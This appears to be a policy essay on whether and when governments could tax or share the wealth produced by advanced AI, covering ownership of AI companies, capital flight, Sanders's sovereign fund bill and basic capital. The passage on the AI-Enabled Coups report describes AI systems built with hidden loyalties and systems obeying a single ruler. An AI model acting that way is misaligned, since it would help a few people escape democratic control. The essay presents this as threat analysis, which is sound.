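The best-known statistical evidence on wealth and political influence comes from the United States. The political scientist Martin Gilens compared poll responses on proposed policies from people at different income levels with whether the government adopted those policies. He concluded in 2005 that when affluent people and everyone else disagreed, policy was fairly responsive to the affluent and almost unrelated to what everyone else wanted. In 2014 he and Benjamin Page estimated the separate influence of average citizens at 0.03 (standard error 0.08), which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

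Critics doubt that the method can separate the groups' influence. Average and affluent people often want the same things, so the calculation has to assign credit for policies that both support. Bashir (2015), in *Testing Inferences about American Politics*, used simulated data to examine whether such closely correlated opinions could produce extreme but false results, and Gilens and Page published a reply. The political scientist Enns also challenges the central finding. He finds that a proposal is more likely to become law when affluent people support it more than others do, but in a 2026 exchange on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog he argues that any such advantage would work through a different mechanism from the one Gilens describes.

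Studies that cover other countries or use other methods give mixed results. *Economic Inequality and Political Responsiveness* (Elkjær and Klitgaard, 2021) collects 1,163 estimates from 25 studies. Together they suggest that policy reflects the preferences of the rich better than those of other people, but the estimates vary considerably. WealthPol's *What Do We Know About the Link Between Affluence and Political Responsiveness?* lists studies that found no link between income and responsiveness, and one that found that redistribution policy follows middle-class opinion most closely.

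The "affluent" in Gilens's research are roughly the richest fifth of Americans, a group that includes many dentists and school principals. Opinion polls reach too few billionaires to measure their views separately. The research therefore provides little evidence about the owners of a new technology, who might number a few hundred and could pay for an entire ballot campaign. Even for them, money does not guarantee success. In 2026 wealthy Californians sponsored Propositions 41 and 42, and voters passed only one.

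## Whether the same conditions would hold for wealth from advanced AI

The wealth that investors expect from AI lies mostly in the share prices of a few American companies. On 30 October 2026 Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that run AI, was worth $4.93 trillion, just behind Apple, according to The Straits Times' *Apple overtakes Nvidia to become world’s most valuable company* (2026). Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, went public in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. SpaceX, which builds AI models as well as rockets, had listed in June at $1.77 trillion, as Oreskovic reports in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (2026). Investors expect OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, to list next year, according to Parekh's *AI* (2026).

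These values change quickly. Anthropic's shares opened on 19 November at $111.50, a third above the previous night's offer price, briefly valuing the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin's *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, 2026). A levy assessed at the offer price would have raised a quarter less than one assessed at the opening price. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia stock crash* (2026) reports that by the next day Nvidia had fallen to fourth place among American companies after weeks of decline. Some of this wealth could disappear before any government taxes it, and an owner assessed at the peak would owe tax on wealth he no longer had.

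### Who owns the companies

Anthropic's stock market filing shows that each of its seven co-founders owns about 240 million shares, or 1.4 per cent of the company, and that together they own roughly 10 per cent (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*). At the offer price each stake was worth about $20 billion. Anyone can now look up these holdings, whereas tax officials after the First World War spent years trying to establish what rich families owned.

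Control of Anthropic is more concentrated than ownership. The founders jointly hold a Class F share, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects them to use it to run the company indefinitely. With the employees' support, they can also overrule the trust that Anthropic set up to oversee the company. A levy that took half of the founders' ordinary shares might therefore leave them in charge.

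The co-founders have promised to give away most of their wealth, and the company has put 5 per cent of its shares into a public benefit fund. Those shares were worth about $70 billion at the offer price, compared with the $100 billion that the sponsors of California's failed levy hoped to raise from all the state's billionaires. But these contributions are voluntary, and no legislature decides how to spend them.

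Anthropic also set aside up to a fifth of its offering for ordinary investors, according to Revell (2026), in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*. The offering was only about 5 per cent of the company, so their part came to at most about 1 per cent of Anthropic. Many more people hold shares in AI companies through pension funds, though most of them hold very little. In 2023 the richest 1 per cent of American households owned 54 per cent of the listed shares that households held, and the poorer half owned 1 per cent, according to figures that Trammell and Patel cite in *Capital in the 22nd Century*. If the total value of household-held shares rose by $1 trillion, the poorer half of the population would gain about $60 each.

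It is hard to know how much of this wealth is a windfall. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier, which suggests that early investors received far more than was needed to persuade them to invest. But the company also has large obligations. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami 2026) reports that the filing shows $417 billion of future leases for computing and infrastructure, and Mowshowitz puts the company's total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. Shareholders could lose everything if customers stopped paying, and they would not have taken that risk without the chance of a very large return.

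### An economy in which only ownership pays

In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the economist Thomas Piketty argued that wealth tends to become ever more concentrated unless wars, taxes or spendthrift heirs intervene. The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past but would be right about a world in which machines could do all the work.

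Trammell and Patel's argument depends on whether machines need workers. Suppose a country's 100 machines each earn $10 a year for their owners, $1,000 in all, and the owners double the number of machines. If there are too few workers to run them, each machine might earn only $4. The owners' total income would then fall to $800, and wages would rise as employers competed for workers. If the machines need no workers, each might still earn $9, and the owners' income would rise to $1,800. For most of modern history the first case has been closer to the truth, so saving by the rich has tended to raise wages, and the share of income going to owners of capital has stayed between 20 and 40 per cent in rich countries. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that machines are not good substitutes for workers in the American economy.

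If AI and robots became capable enough for owners to add machines without needing more people, the capital share would rise towards 100 per cent, and a person's income would depend almost entirely on what they owned. In the United States, the Gini index is 0.42 for income and 0.75 for wealth. Trammell and Patel imagine the income Gini settling at around 0.95, even if everyone saved the same proportion and earned the same return. The highest national income Gini on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

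Rich people also save more and earn higher returns, so the gap would keep widening. Private companies, which small investors usually cannot buy into, held 8 per cent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 per cent today. The poorer half of Americans have about half their wealth in their homes, and an old house would gain little from automation. Trammell and Patel conclude that without heavy taxes on capital, almost everything would eventually belong to the people who were richest at the time of the change, or to their heirs.

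The conclusion follows if one accepts the assumptions, and critics have mostly attacked those. Trammell and Patel assume that people would still own the machines. If AI systems made all the investment decisions and could hold property, they might come to own most of the wealth, and a tax that moved money between people would miss the larger transfer from people to AI. Trammell and Patel also assume that courts would protect private property of any size indefinitely, although they propose taxing much of it away. They particularly recommend taxing large inheritances, which would raise little if medical advances meant that rich people seldom died.

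Other critics ask why the gap would matter if everyone could live well. A person with a hundred times today's income might not mind that someone else owned a planet. A better reason to worry is that great wealth buys influence over government, and Trammell and Patel agree that spreading power is a large part of their purpose. They accept that a consumption tax could equalise what people can spend, but argue that only redistributing capital would keep economic power widely spread.

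### An illustration of compounding

The following numbers are invented to show how the arithmetic works. A group of owners starts with 2 per cent of a country's wealth. Their wealth grows by 40 per cent a year and everyone else's by 5 per cent. After t years the owners' share is

s = (0.02 × 1.4^t) / (0.02 × 1.4^t + 0.98 × 1.05^t)

Suppose the state then takes a fraction x of the owners' wealth and distributes it to everyone else. To bring the owners back to 2 per cent, it needs

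x = 1 − 0.02 / s

| Year | Owners' share of wealth (per cent) | Levy needed to return them to 2 per cent (per cent) | Yield of a 10 per cent levy, relative to everyone else's wealth (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 8 | 75 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 27 | 92 | 3.6 |
| 15 | 60 | 97 | 15 |
| 20 | 87 | 98 | 64 |

By year 5, undoing the concentration would take a tax rate like the one Japan imposed on its 5,000 richest households under military occupation. A 50 per cent levy like West Germany's, applied in year 10, would cut the owners' share from 27 to 13 per cent, its level three years earlier. A government that acted from the start could hold the owners' share at 2 per cent by taking about 24.5 per cent of their wealth every year, or 86 per cent of each year's gain.

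The last column gives the opposite impression. A 10 per cent levy would add almost nothing to everyone else's wealth in year 5, but would increase it by nearly two thirds in year 20. In this example, it becomes harder every year to restore the old distribution but easier to make everyone else much better off. Much of the disagreement about waiting is about which of these goals a government should pursue.

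Owners might not be able to earn 40 per cent a year for so long. By year 20 total wealth would be growing by about 35 per cent a year, which is conceivable only if machines were building more machines with very little human help. Competition could also spread the gains. Trammell and Patel point out that most of the profit from past technologies went to people who used them, such as the farmers and merchants who sent goods by rail, rather than to the inventors. In 2004 the economist William Nordhaus estimated that American innovators had kept only about 2 per cent of the value their inventions created.

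### What owners could move

The historical recoveries went best where owners could not put the asset out of reach. A data centre seems hard to put out of reach, since it stands on a known site and needs a building permit and a very large supply of electricity. Its chips, however, lose about 30 per cent of their value each year, according to an estimate that Trammell and Patel cite, so only a third is left after three years. Norway could tax an oil platform for decades after a company had built it, but an AI company that disliked a new tax could put its next chips in another country. Within a few years the old site would hold little worth taxing.

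Fast growth shortens this period further. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, one raises its tax, and he puts all his new investment into the other. If capital earns 5 per cent a year and he reinvests all of it, he will have twice as much capital in the low-tax country as in the high-tax one after about eight years. If capital earns 100 per cent a year, that takes about seven months. Trammell and Patel add that factories without workers could be built almost anywhere, perhaps even in international waters or in space. Today the large economies can press a small tax haven to cooperate, but a haven full of robot factories might outgrow the countries pressing it.

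Software can move abroad fastest of all. Multinational companies already transfer ownership of patents and code to affiliates in low-tax countries and record the resulting profits there, as Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) describe in *Position*, a paper on taxing the use of AI. A company can also copy a trained model to a foreign data centre in hours, but it needs chips there to run it.

Owners of AI company shares could not easily escape federal taxes by moving. California's billionaires could avoid a state tax by moving to Texas or Florida, but the United States taxes its citizens wherever they live, and it taxes wealthy people who renounce their citizenship as if they had sold their assets. As long as the main AI companies remain American, Congress can also make laws about the shares themselves, whoever holds them. Other governments, such as those of France or Kenya, can tax what AI companies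 sell to their residents but have little power over shareholders in California.

### Time, and a reason to act

West Germany took four years to agree on its levy, but the delay did little harm because capital controls kept the money in the country. In the illustration above, a government that started drafting a law when the owners held 10 per cent of wealth and passed it four years later would find them holding 27 per cent. An early assessment date would not solve this, because the tax would cover only their wealth in the first year. The owners would keep all the growth since then, which would make up nearly three quarters of their wealth when the law passed.

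A tax that is in force before the boom avoids the delay, as Norway's oil tax did. Governments already tax company profits, capital gains and inheritances, so they would collect some revenue from an AI boom even without new laws. Many of the gains would go untaxed, though, because shareholders owe no income tax on the gains from shares they do not sell.

Growth may also be slower than the illustration assumes. Company valuations have risen faster than profits, and businesses take time to reorganise their work around new machines. If the change took thirty years, legislators would have as much time to respond as American reformers had between the first great industrial fortunes and the income tax.

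Scheve and Stasavage's account of the wartime taxes depends on voters believing that the state had favoured the rich, and a slow loss of jobs might not create that belief. British workers' real wages stagnated for about forty years from 1790 while output per worker rose quickly, which economic historians call Engels' pause. Parliament abolished the wartime income tax in 1816, in the middle of the pause, and did not tax the mill owners to compensate the weavers. It did not bring the income tax back until 1842, at about 3 per cent.

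A sudden rise in unemployment would look more like an emergency, and workers in 2026 can vote, whereas most British weavers could not. People might also come to think AI companies owe them something for training models on the public's writing and pictures. A similar argument for compensation worked in 1917, but this one would depend on voters feeling strongly about something much less painful than conscription.

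Some owners of AI companies say they expect to be taxed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2025 that the response to AI would involve "taxes on people like me", and OpenAI has suggested higher taxes on capital gains at the top, according to *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026). Such statements are easy to make before a bill exists. When California's voters considered an actual tax, technology founders funded much of the campaign against it.

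### If governments no longer needed their citizens

Governments in the two world wars needed millions of soldiers and factory workers, and Hemel suspects that this gave ordinary people the bargaining power to win high taxes on the rich. Several writers fear that AI could remove that power. *The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 series of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, compares AI with oil. A government funded by taxes on wages benefits from building schools and hospitals, because educated and healthy people earn more, while one funded by oil can neglect its people and still pay its army. If AI produced most of a country's income, companies and states would have the same weak incentive to invest in people, and people would have less power to protest by withholding their work.

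Irwin and colleagues make the same comparison and want new taxes in place before governments lose their incentive to care. They list Saudi Arabia, Oman and Venezuela as oil states where most citizens live in abject poverty, but this is untrue of Saudi Arabia and Oman. Rulers there have spent heavily on their citizens while giving them little political power, which may be a better guide to what an AI-rich autocracy would look like. Norway's government has stayed responsive despite its oil income, but the country was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it still needs its workers.

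*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, extends the worry beyond government revenue. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people to function. Companies need workers and customers, ministries need officials, and armies need soldiers who might refuse an order. As AI takes over each role, the institution has less reason to respond to people, even if nobody plans this and no AI system rebels. These changes reinforce one another. Companies that no longer depend on workers can spend their profits lobbying for laws that suit them, and those laws speed up the replacement of workers elsewhere.

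In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the rich make concessions only because the poor might revolt, so they would make none if an automated police force made revolt impossible. Most rich countries already have universal suffrage, though, so the question is whether voters could still secure redistribution once they could not revolt and the economy did not need their labour. Political scientists have no evidence on this, because every modern democracy has needed its citizens' labour.

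Trammell and Patel think democracy could survive. They argue that people have influence if they are necessary for production or could do serious damage, and that AI may give ordinary people more destructive power even as it makes workers unnecessary. Kulveit rejected this in a comment on their essay, arguing that weapons such as engineered viruses threaten people more than they threaten a state run by machines, and that a government that feared its citizens would have a reason to watch them more closely or to want fewer of them. Kulveit seems right that a capacity for mass killing is a poor basis for tax policy, and most voters would not want their government to depend on it.

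*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research group Forethought, describes a danger that would arrive much faster. Anyone who seizes a state today needs many others to cooperate. The August 1991 coup attempt in the Soviet Union failed partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. The report describes three ways AI could remove this protection. A head of state could replace officers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. A developer could build hidden loyalties into systems that the army and government later adopt. A small group, perhaps inside one company, could have sole access to systems far better than anyone else's at strategy, persuasion and hacking.

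A successful coup would close every option for redistribution at once, including taxes that had been in force for a century. None of the historical cases prepares a government for that, because the landlords and shareholders who lost out could bribe, lobby or emigrate but could not replace the army. The remedies that Davidson and colleagues propose, such as independently checking AI systems for hidden loyalties and requiring those used in government to follow the law, have little to do with tax. Their report describes what might become possible and does not establish how likely it is. Highly capable AI systems could also make coups harder if they refused illegal orders more reliably than soldiers do.

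### The case for waiting

States still have most of the advantages that these writers expect them to lose. Police and courts enforce the ownership of shares, and officials decide who may build a data centre, connect it to the grid or export its chips. In China, for example, regulators stopped the share offering of Ant Group, the payments company founded by Jack Ma, in November 2020, two days before trading was due to begin. The following April they fined his other company, Alibaba, 18.2 billion yuan. This suggests that large technology companies are not yet beyond a government's reach, although a democracy could not act so abruptly, and China's case is no evidence that a state with such power would share the proceeds.

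Vernon's obsolescing bargain, in which a government gains bargaining power once a company has sunk its investment, also favours governments for a time. AI companies have committed hundreds of billions of dollars to data centres, and an owner would rather pay a higher tax on a finished building than abandon it. Chips have a short life, so governments keep this advantage only while companies keep reinvesting, but companies that want to build again need the same officials' permission.

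Trammell and Patel give two reasons why redistribution could become easier while democracy lasts. High taxes would no longer discourage hard work, because machines would do the work, and people tend to see income from inherited capital as less deserved than wages. Growth would also lower the tax rate needed to replace lost wages. Suppose a country's income is 100, of which workers earn 60. If income grew tenfold and all of it went to owners, a 6 per cent tax would replace the lost wages. If income had grown only to 120 when wages had fallen to 40, replacing the lost wages would take a quarter of the owners' income.

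Jackson and Kanik examine this timing with a formal model that has three kinds of worker. AI can replace some of them, such as customer service agents and routine programmers. Others, such as machine learning engineers, help to produce AI and can also work elsewhere. A third group, including nurses and managers, works alongside AI without building it. While AI is spreading, it holds down the pay of the workers it replaces, because nobody will pay them more than the machine costs. Engineers' pay rises because AI companies must outbid other employers for them. In the simplest version of the model, the engineers' wage divided by the replaceable workers' wage is

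(Φ × A)^(1/α)

where A is the productivity of AI, α is the engineers' share of the cost of producing it, and Φ is a constant that depends on that share. If α is one half, a doubling of AI's productivity quadruples the ratio. Nothing in the formula depends on how many workers of either kind there are.

The tax that would compensate the losers depends on the government's goal. The invented figures below use equal numbers of engineers and clerks, and AI can replace the clerks.

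| Stage | Clerk's pay | Engineer's pay | Tax on engineers that keeps clerks at 50 (per cent) | Tax on engineers that keeps clerks' share of combined pay at a third (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 50 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Early | 40 | 120 | 8 | 11 |
| Later | 30 | 200 | 10 | 23 |
| Much later | 30 | 600 | 3 | 30 |

In Jackson and Kanik's model, the tax rises for a while and then falls if the government wants only to keep clerks as well off as before. If it wants them to share equally in the growth, the tax keeps rising.

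They also consider a single company that controls the supply of AI. At first, its profits grow more slowly than the losses of the workers it displaces, so a tax on those profits could not fully compensate them, and the government would have to tax engineers as well. As AI improves, the profits overtake the losses, and a profits tax alone becomes enough. This result supports patience about the profits tax but not about helping workers, who lose most of their bargaining position in the period when there is least profit to tax.

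The model leaves out the risk of waiting, because the government can tax the monopolist as easily at the end as at the beginning, and the monopolist never spends money on politics or moves abroad. Many people also stay in work throughout, so the model has little bearing on an economy in which machines do nearly everything. Under these assumptions, early profits are a poor measure of what the state could collect later.

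A low tax rate is easier to pass than a high one only if the owners have not gained control of the decision. Taxpayers resisted Britain's mild land taxes before the First World War and got the money back in 1920. Owners who kept 94 per cent of national income could end a payment worth the other 6 per cent by winning one parliamentary majority, so the people who depended on it would need a majority in every parliament to keep it.

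Taxing early to redistribute wealth would also reduce output, and Trammell and Patel think the loss would be larger with advanced AI than it is now. In today's economy, a tax that reduces saving makes a country somewhat poorer but does not slow its growth permanently, because long-run growth depends on new technology. If machines built machines, less saving would mean fewer machines to build the next ones, and growth would slow for as long as the tax lasted. If a tax on capital cut growth from 10 to 9 per cent a year, the economy would be 17 per cent smaller after twenty years than without the tax.

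## Proposals to secure a public share of AI wealth early

A tax on existing AI fortunes would be hard to pass because their owners have a great deal to lose and plenty of money to spend on politics. Several proposals would instead give the public a claim on AI companies before anyone knows which will succeed or how much they will earn. Huang and Manning, in *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth*, call this predistribution. They argue that by the time a country sees that it needs heavy redistribution, it may no longer have the power to carry it out. Their main American example is the GI Bill of 1944, which paid for veterans' education and helped them buy homes. It supports their case only weakly, because Congress was rewarding people who had fought in a war. Norway's claim to its seabed, made years before anyone found oil there, is a closer parallel.

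A government can buy a stake in AI companies early or take one without paying. Suppose investors value an AI company at $100 billion because they see a one in ten chance that it will be worth $1 trillion and otherwise expect it to be worth nothing. A government that buys a tenth of the company for $10 billion will, on average, get its money back, and it gains at the owners' expense only if investors have underestimated AI. The stake is still useful as insurance. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) point out in *Public finance in the age of AI* that shares would pay most if AI displaced workers on a large scale, when taxes on wages would bring in least. If the government takes the tenth without paying, it imposes a capital levy of $10 billion, whereas taking the same stake after the company succeeded would cost the owners $100 billion.

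### Promises by the companies

The Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed in 2020, is a contract in which an AI company promises to give away part of its profits if they become enormous. In their illustration, the company gives nothing on profits up to 0.1 per cent of the world's annual output. It gives 1 per cent of profits between 0.1 and 1 per cent of world output, 20 per cent of profits between 1 and 10 per cent, and 50 per cent of anything above that. If world output were $100 trillion, a company with profits of $2 trillion would owe $209 billion. A company with profits of $100 billion would owe nothing, so signing costs little today.

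This proposal depends the most on acting early, because a company has no reason to sign once it expects to pay. Huang and Manning doubt that it would work even if companies signed early, since a company that had grown so large might be able to evade its promise. It could also keep its reported profits down for years by spending heavily on research.

OpenAI made a promise of this kind and later dropped it. When it created a profit-making arm in 2019, it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money, and anything above the cap was to go to the non-profit that controlled the company. It removed the caps in October 2025, after the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose its reorganisation. The non-profit instead received about 26 per cent of the company, with a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. The non-profit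 may be better off unless OpenAI becomes extraordinarily profitable, but the caps were meant for that case. *Anthropic, OpenAI outline plans to share AI wealth with public* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI was exploring ways to share its profits.

More recent pledges involve shares rather than future profits. The stake Anthropic promised to its public benefit fund was worth about $200 per American at the November offer price. The company did not say whether Americans would receive any shares directly (Sorace, Nitzberg and Kazin, *Anthropic silent on whether it will distribute shares to Americans*, 2026). Elon Musk promised to give every child in America one SpaceX share next year (The National, *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash*, 2026).

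These pledges are more secure than a promise about profits because a company can't easily take back shares it has already given to an independent fund. They could also come late, since a rich owner can give shares away at any time, but nobody can force an owner to give more. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that AI companies may want a public stake as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty making a profit.

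### Who controls the capital

Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, order the main proposals by how much control they give ordinary people over the machines that would produce most income. A universal basic income is a regular cash payment to everyone. Under universal basic capital, everyone owns shares or other assets and lives partly on the income from them. A sovereign wealth fund, like Norway's, is a state-owned fund that holds investments for the public.

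| Proposal, from least to most control | What people hold | If the company moves abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Nothing | Payments depend on the donors |
| Universal basic income | A vote for the politicians who set the tax and the payment | The state may lose the tax |
| Sovereign wealth fund | A vote for the politicians who oversee the fund | The fund keeps its shares, votes and dividends |
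| Universal basic capital | Their own shares | People keep their shares and dividends |
| Basic capital with kill switches | Machines that they can shut down themselves | People can still switch off their own machines |

The last row is a thought experiment about a substitute for the strike. Workers can stop production by staying at home, and people who no longer work might stop it by switching off equipment. Trammell and Ho concede that the risks would be immense if this were done badly, since the equipment could include critical infrastructure.

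They also doubt the common claim that a basic income could not last once people's work had lost its value. Rich countries already pay large sums to elderly and disabled people whose labour employers do not want. Pensions are a hopeful but imperfect example, because most workers expect to grow old and so have a reason to support them, while the owners of AI companies would not expect to need a basic income.

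Owning capital may be safer than relying on a payment, and Trammell and Ho give three reasons why the state might provide that capital directly instead of handing out cash for people to buy shares themselves. People used to living on wages might save too little, a large fund can invest more cheaply than millions of small savers, and widely spread ownership would protect everyone from the political power of a few owners.

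### Public funds that hold shares

Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed the largest fund. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) describes his American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which would impose a one-time tax of 50 per cent, paid in shares, on AI companies with annual sales above $200 million. A board of seven, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the shares and could oppose decisions that threatened widespread job losses. The fund could never sell its holdings or bail out an AI company. Each year Congress could spend 5 per cent of the holdings' average market value, and Sanders expected the first dividends to be about $1,000 per person.

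Paying in shares, as some Japanese taxpayers did after 1946, solves two problems that defeated earlier levies. Owners do not have to raise cash, and founders cannot avoid the tax by leaving the country, because the company itself transfers the shares. The bill also has rules against companies moving abroad to avoid the tax.

The dividend is harder to achieve. Paying $1,000 to each of about 340 million people would take shares worth $6.8 trillion, so the companies would have to be worth $13.6 trillion. Sanders said the money would come from the companies' own dividends but acknowledged that many of them make no profit. With half the votes, the fund could press for larger payouts, but the companies would have less to invest.

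The bill had little chance in a Republican Congress, and it will lapse when that Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both houses pass it first. The Congressional Research Service warns in *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) that companies or shareholders might challenge it as unconstitutional. They could argue that it takes private property without compensation, or that it is a direct tax, which Congress must divide among the states by population. The direct-tax argument defeated the income tax of 1894.

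President Trump has discussed voluntary public stakes in AI companies with the industry. Stan (2026) reported in June, in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, that no legal mechanism existed for such a stake, and the White House had published no details by the end of July. However, the government has already invested $8.9 billion in the chipmaker Intel. OpenAI has suggested a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. Britain launched a £500 million fund for its own AI start-ups in 2026, less than 0.05% of Anthropic's value when it went public.

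A state can buy shares late, but it will pay a price that already includes the gains. It can seize them late only while it still has power over the companies. A later government can also sell the public's shares, as Britain did with its North Sea oil stakes in the 1980s. Sanders's bill would ban such sales, but an ordinary act of Congress could remove the ban. Alaska's oil fund has stronger protection, because the state constitution forbids spending the principal, but the constitution does not protect the yearly dividend. In 2016 the governor cut the dividend by about half to save money, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut.

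### Basic capital and basic income

Shares that people own individually would be harder for a government to raid. The United States already has a very small version. Under the Trump Accounts programme, the Treasury deposits $1,000 for each American child born from 2025 to 2028 and invests it in American shares until the child is 18. In November the Treasury secretary said that an Anthropic co-founder planned a large donation to the programme, but did not name the donor or give an amount (EconoTimes' *Bessent Says Anthropic Founder Plans Large Trump Accounts Donation* (2026)).

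Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, compare basic capital with a basic income paid for by taxing capital. In theory, if the state took all income from capital and shared it equally, everyone would receive the same income as if they owned equal shares of the capital. But under the tax, a few people would still own the assets and would have reason to hide them, move them abroad or understate their value. Growiec and colleagues also predict, while calling the point speculative, that these owners would lobby for the basic income to grow more slowly than the economy.

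Owners could gain a great deal without repealing a basic income if it grew more slowly than the economy. Suppose the payment starts at 20 per cent of national income, the economy grows by 10 per cent a year, and parliament raises the payment by only 3 per cent a year. After twenty years the payment would be 80 per cent larger but worth only about 5 per cent of national income. Most recipients might not object, since they would be better off every year. Basic capital avoids this because dividends rise with profits.

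Basic capital works only if people can't sell it. South Korean landlords sold their land bonds cheaply when they needed money for food and rent, and poor shareholders might do the same. A ban on sales would have to survive pressure from shareholders who would prefer the cash. Companies could also reduce small owners' claim on profits by issuing new shares or by moving profits into a subsidiary the public did not own.

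A basic income can start late, as long as the government can still tax capital. Basic capital needs shares to distribute, so it has the same deadline as a public fund. Growiec and colleagues describe one plan with an earlier deadline. In that plan, proposed by Larsen and colleagues, governments would cap the production of chips and robots, auction permits to build them, and pay the proceeds to citizens. Companies would pay before building, which makes evasion harder, but the auctions would raise little if most of the machines already existed.

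### Korinek and Lockwood's two stages

Korinek and Lockwood ask which taxes would do the least economic damage as work loses its value. In the first stage they consider, AI displaces workers but people still consume most of what the economy produces. Because taxes on wages raise less and less, Korinek and Lockwood recommend relying mainly on consumption taxes, with equal payments to everyone to make the system progressive.

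They prefer consumption taxes because a constant one does not discourage saving. With a 25 per cent tax, $100 buys goods worth $80 before tax. Someone who saves the $100 for a year at 5 per cent can buy goods worth $84, so the reward for waiting is still 5 per cent. The tax also reaches wealth that people already own, since they pay it whenever they spend that wealth. In general a consumption tax at rate τ has the same effect as a tax on wages plus a one-off levy on existing wealth, both at the rate

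τ / (1 + τ)

Under a 25 per cent consumption tax, both rates are 20 per cent. But a founder who never spends his fortune pays almost nothing and keeps the political power that comes with it. Governments could introduce this tax late, and those that already collect value added tax could do so faster. The United States has no national value added tax.

Several American proposals would tax AI use directly, often by the token, the fragment of text that a language model processes. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) lists them, including a federal charge per token proposed by the investor Mark Cuban and a 3 per cent levy on model revenue suggested by Amodei. None was law by June. The 3 per cent levy would have raised about $1 billion from Anthropic's sales in the first nine months of 2026. Dave Friedman objects that providers decide how to count tokens and that token prices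 have fallen about 200-fold a year. A tax of $1 per million tokens would be 10 per cent of the price when they cost $10, but 20 times the price after a 200-fold fall. A tax set as a percentage of the price avoids the problem of falling prices. Korinek and Lockwood would exempt business use, because taxing a hospital's software raises the cost of treating its patients.

Growiec and colleagues think a token tax would eventually raise very little. In their model, output is

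Y = F(K, G(H, AI))

where K is physical capital, including chips and robots, H is human thinking and AI is software. Software can replace human thinking but cannot replace machines. Since it is cheap to copy, chips and robots become the scarce input and their owners collect almost all the income. This assumes that competition drives down the price of software. A company with the only model good enough for some job could go on charging for it. On this view a token tax has to come early, while AI software still commands a high price.

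In Korinek and Lockwood's second stage, AI systems, or a few owners who already have all they want, reinvest most output, so a consumption tax misses it. They propose an annual tax on the AI's capital and compare it to harvesting a growing tree. If people value consumption a year from now at a fraction β of the same consumption today, and each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to their welfare, the best constant rate is

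τ = 1 − β

This fraction is commonly put at about 0.96, which gives 4 per cent. The capital's growth rate does not appear in the formula because two effects cancel. Faster growth makes it more rewarding to leave capital untouched, but it also makes people richer later, when extra consumption is worth less to them. If the value of extra consumption falls faster with wealth than the formula assumes, people should take more now. Korinek and Lockwood's example for that case gives 11 per cent.

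The invented figures below show the choice for AI capital that starts at 100 and grows by 20 per cent a year before tax.

| Annual tax on capital (per cent) | Revenue in the first year | Revenue after 20 more years |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.8 | 81 |
| 11 | 13.2 | 49 |
| 20 | 24.0 | 11 |

The 4 per cent rate is meant to give people the best stream of consumption while AI systems or their owners keep all the capital. Preventing a small group's share from growing can take a much higher rate, such as the 24.5 per cent a year needed in the earlier example of wealth growing at 40 per cent. The model also assumes that the AI pays whatever the government asks. In practice, the government would be introducing the tax when it was weakest relative to those who had to pay it. Korinek and Lockwood suggest corporate income tax as a possible foundation. Their Brookings paper describes early preparation as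 preferable to reacting in a crisis, but the later version, *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, presents it only as an alternative.

### Taxing wealth or taxing income

Wossnig simulated an economy in which AI takes over more and more work, and compared taxes on wealth with taxes on annual income. Taxes on wealth lowered the Gini index of wealth from about 0.63 to about 0.15, while an income tax that funded a basic income left it close to 0.63. Households in the model spend most of their wages and save most of their income from capital, so a basic income does little to help poorer people accumulate assets.

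Wossnig warns that these results depend on the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. The model values companies at book value, the recorded cost of their assets, but most of the wealth in AI shares is the market's estimate of future profits. It also assumes, based on research into migration by the rich, that each percentage point of wealth tax moves about 2 per cent of wealth abroad. The departure of billionaires from California before its vote suggests that a few very large fortunes could move much faster. And 0.15 is far below the wealth inequality of any real country, so the direction of the result is more believable than its size.

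A wealth tax also reaches only a country's own residents. In Wossnig's model, the main problem for a country that imports its AI, such as Britain, is the licence fees that flow to foreign owners. Wossnig finds that corporate taxes and taxes on robots or tokens mostly miss these fees, while a tax on the AI company's local sales, or on the fees as they leave the country, reaches them. In the model, the fees stay at about an eighth of national output, whereas Growiec and colleagues expect the income from AI software to dwindle. Britain could introduce a sales tax late, as long as AI companies still wanted British customers, but by then foreign owners would hold more of the country's capital.

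### What acting early could cost

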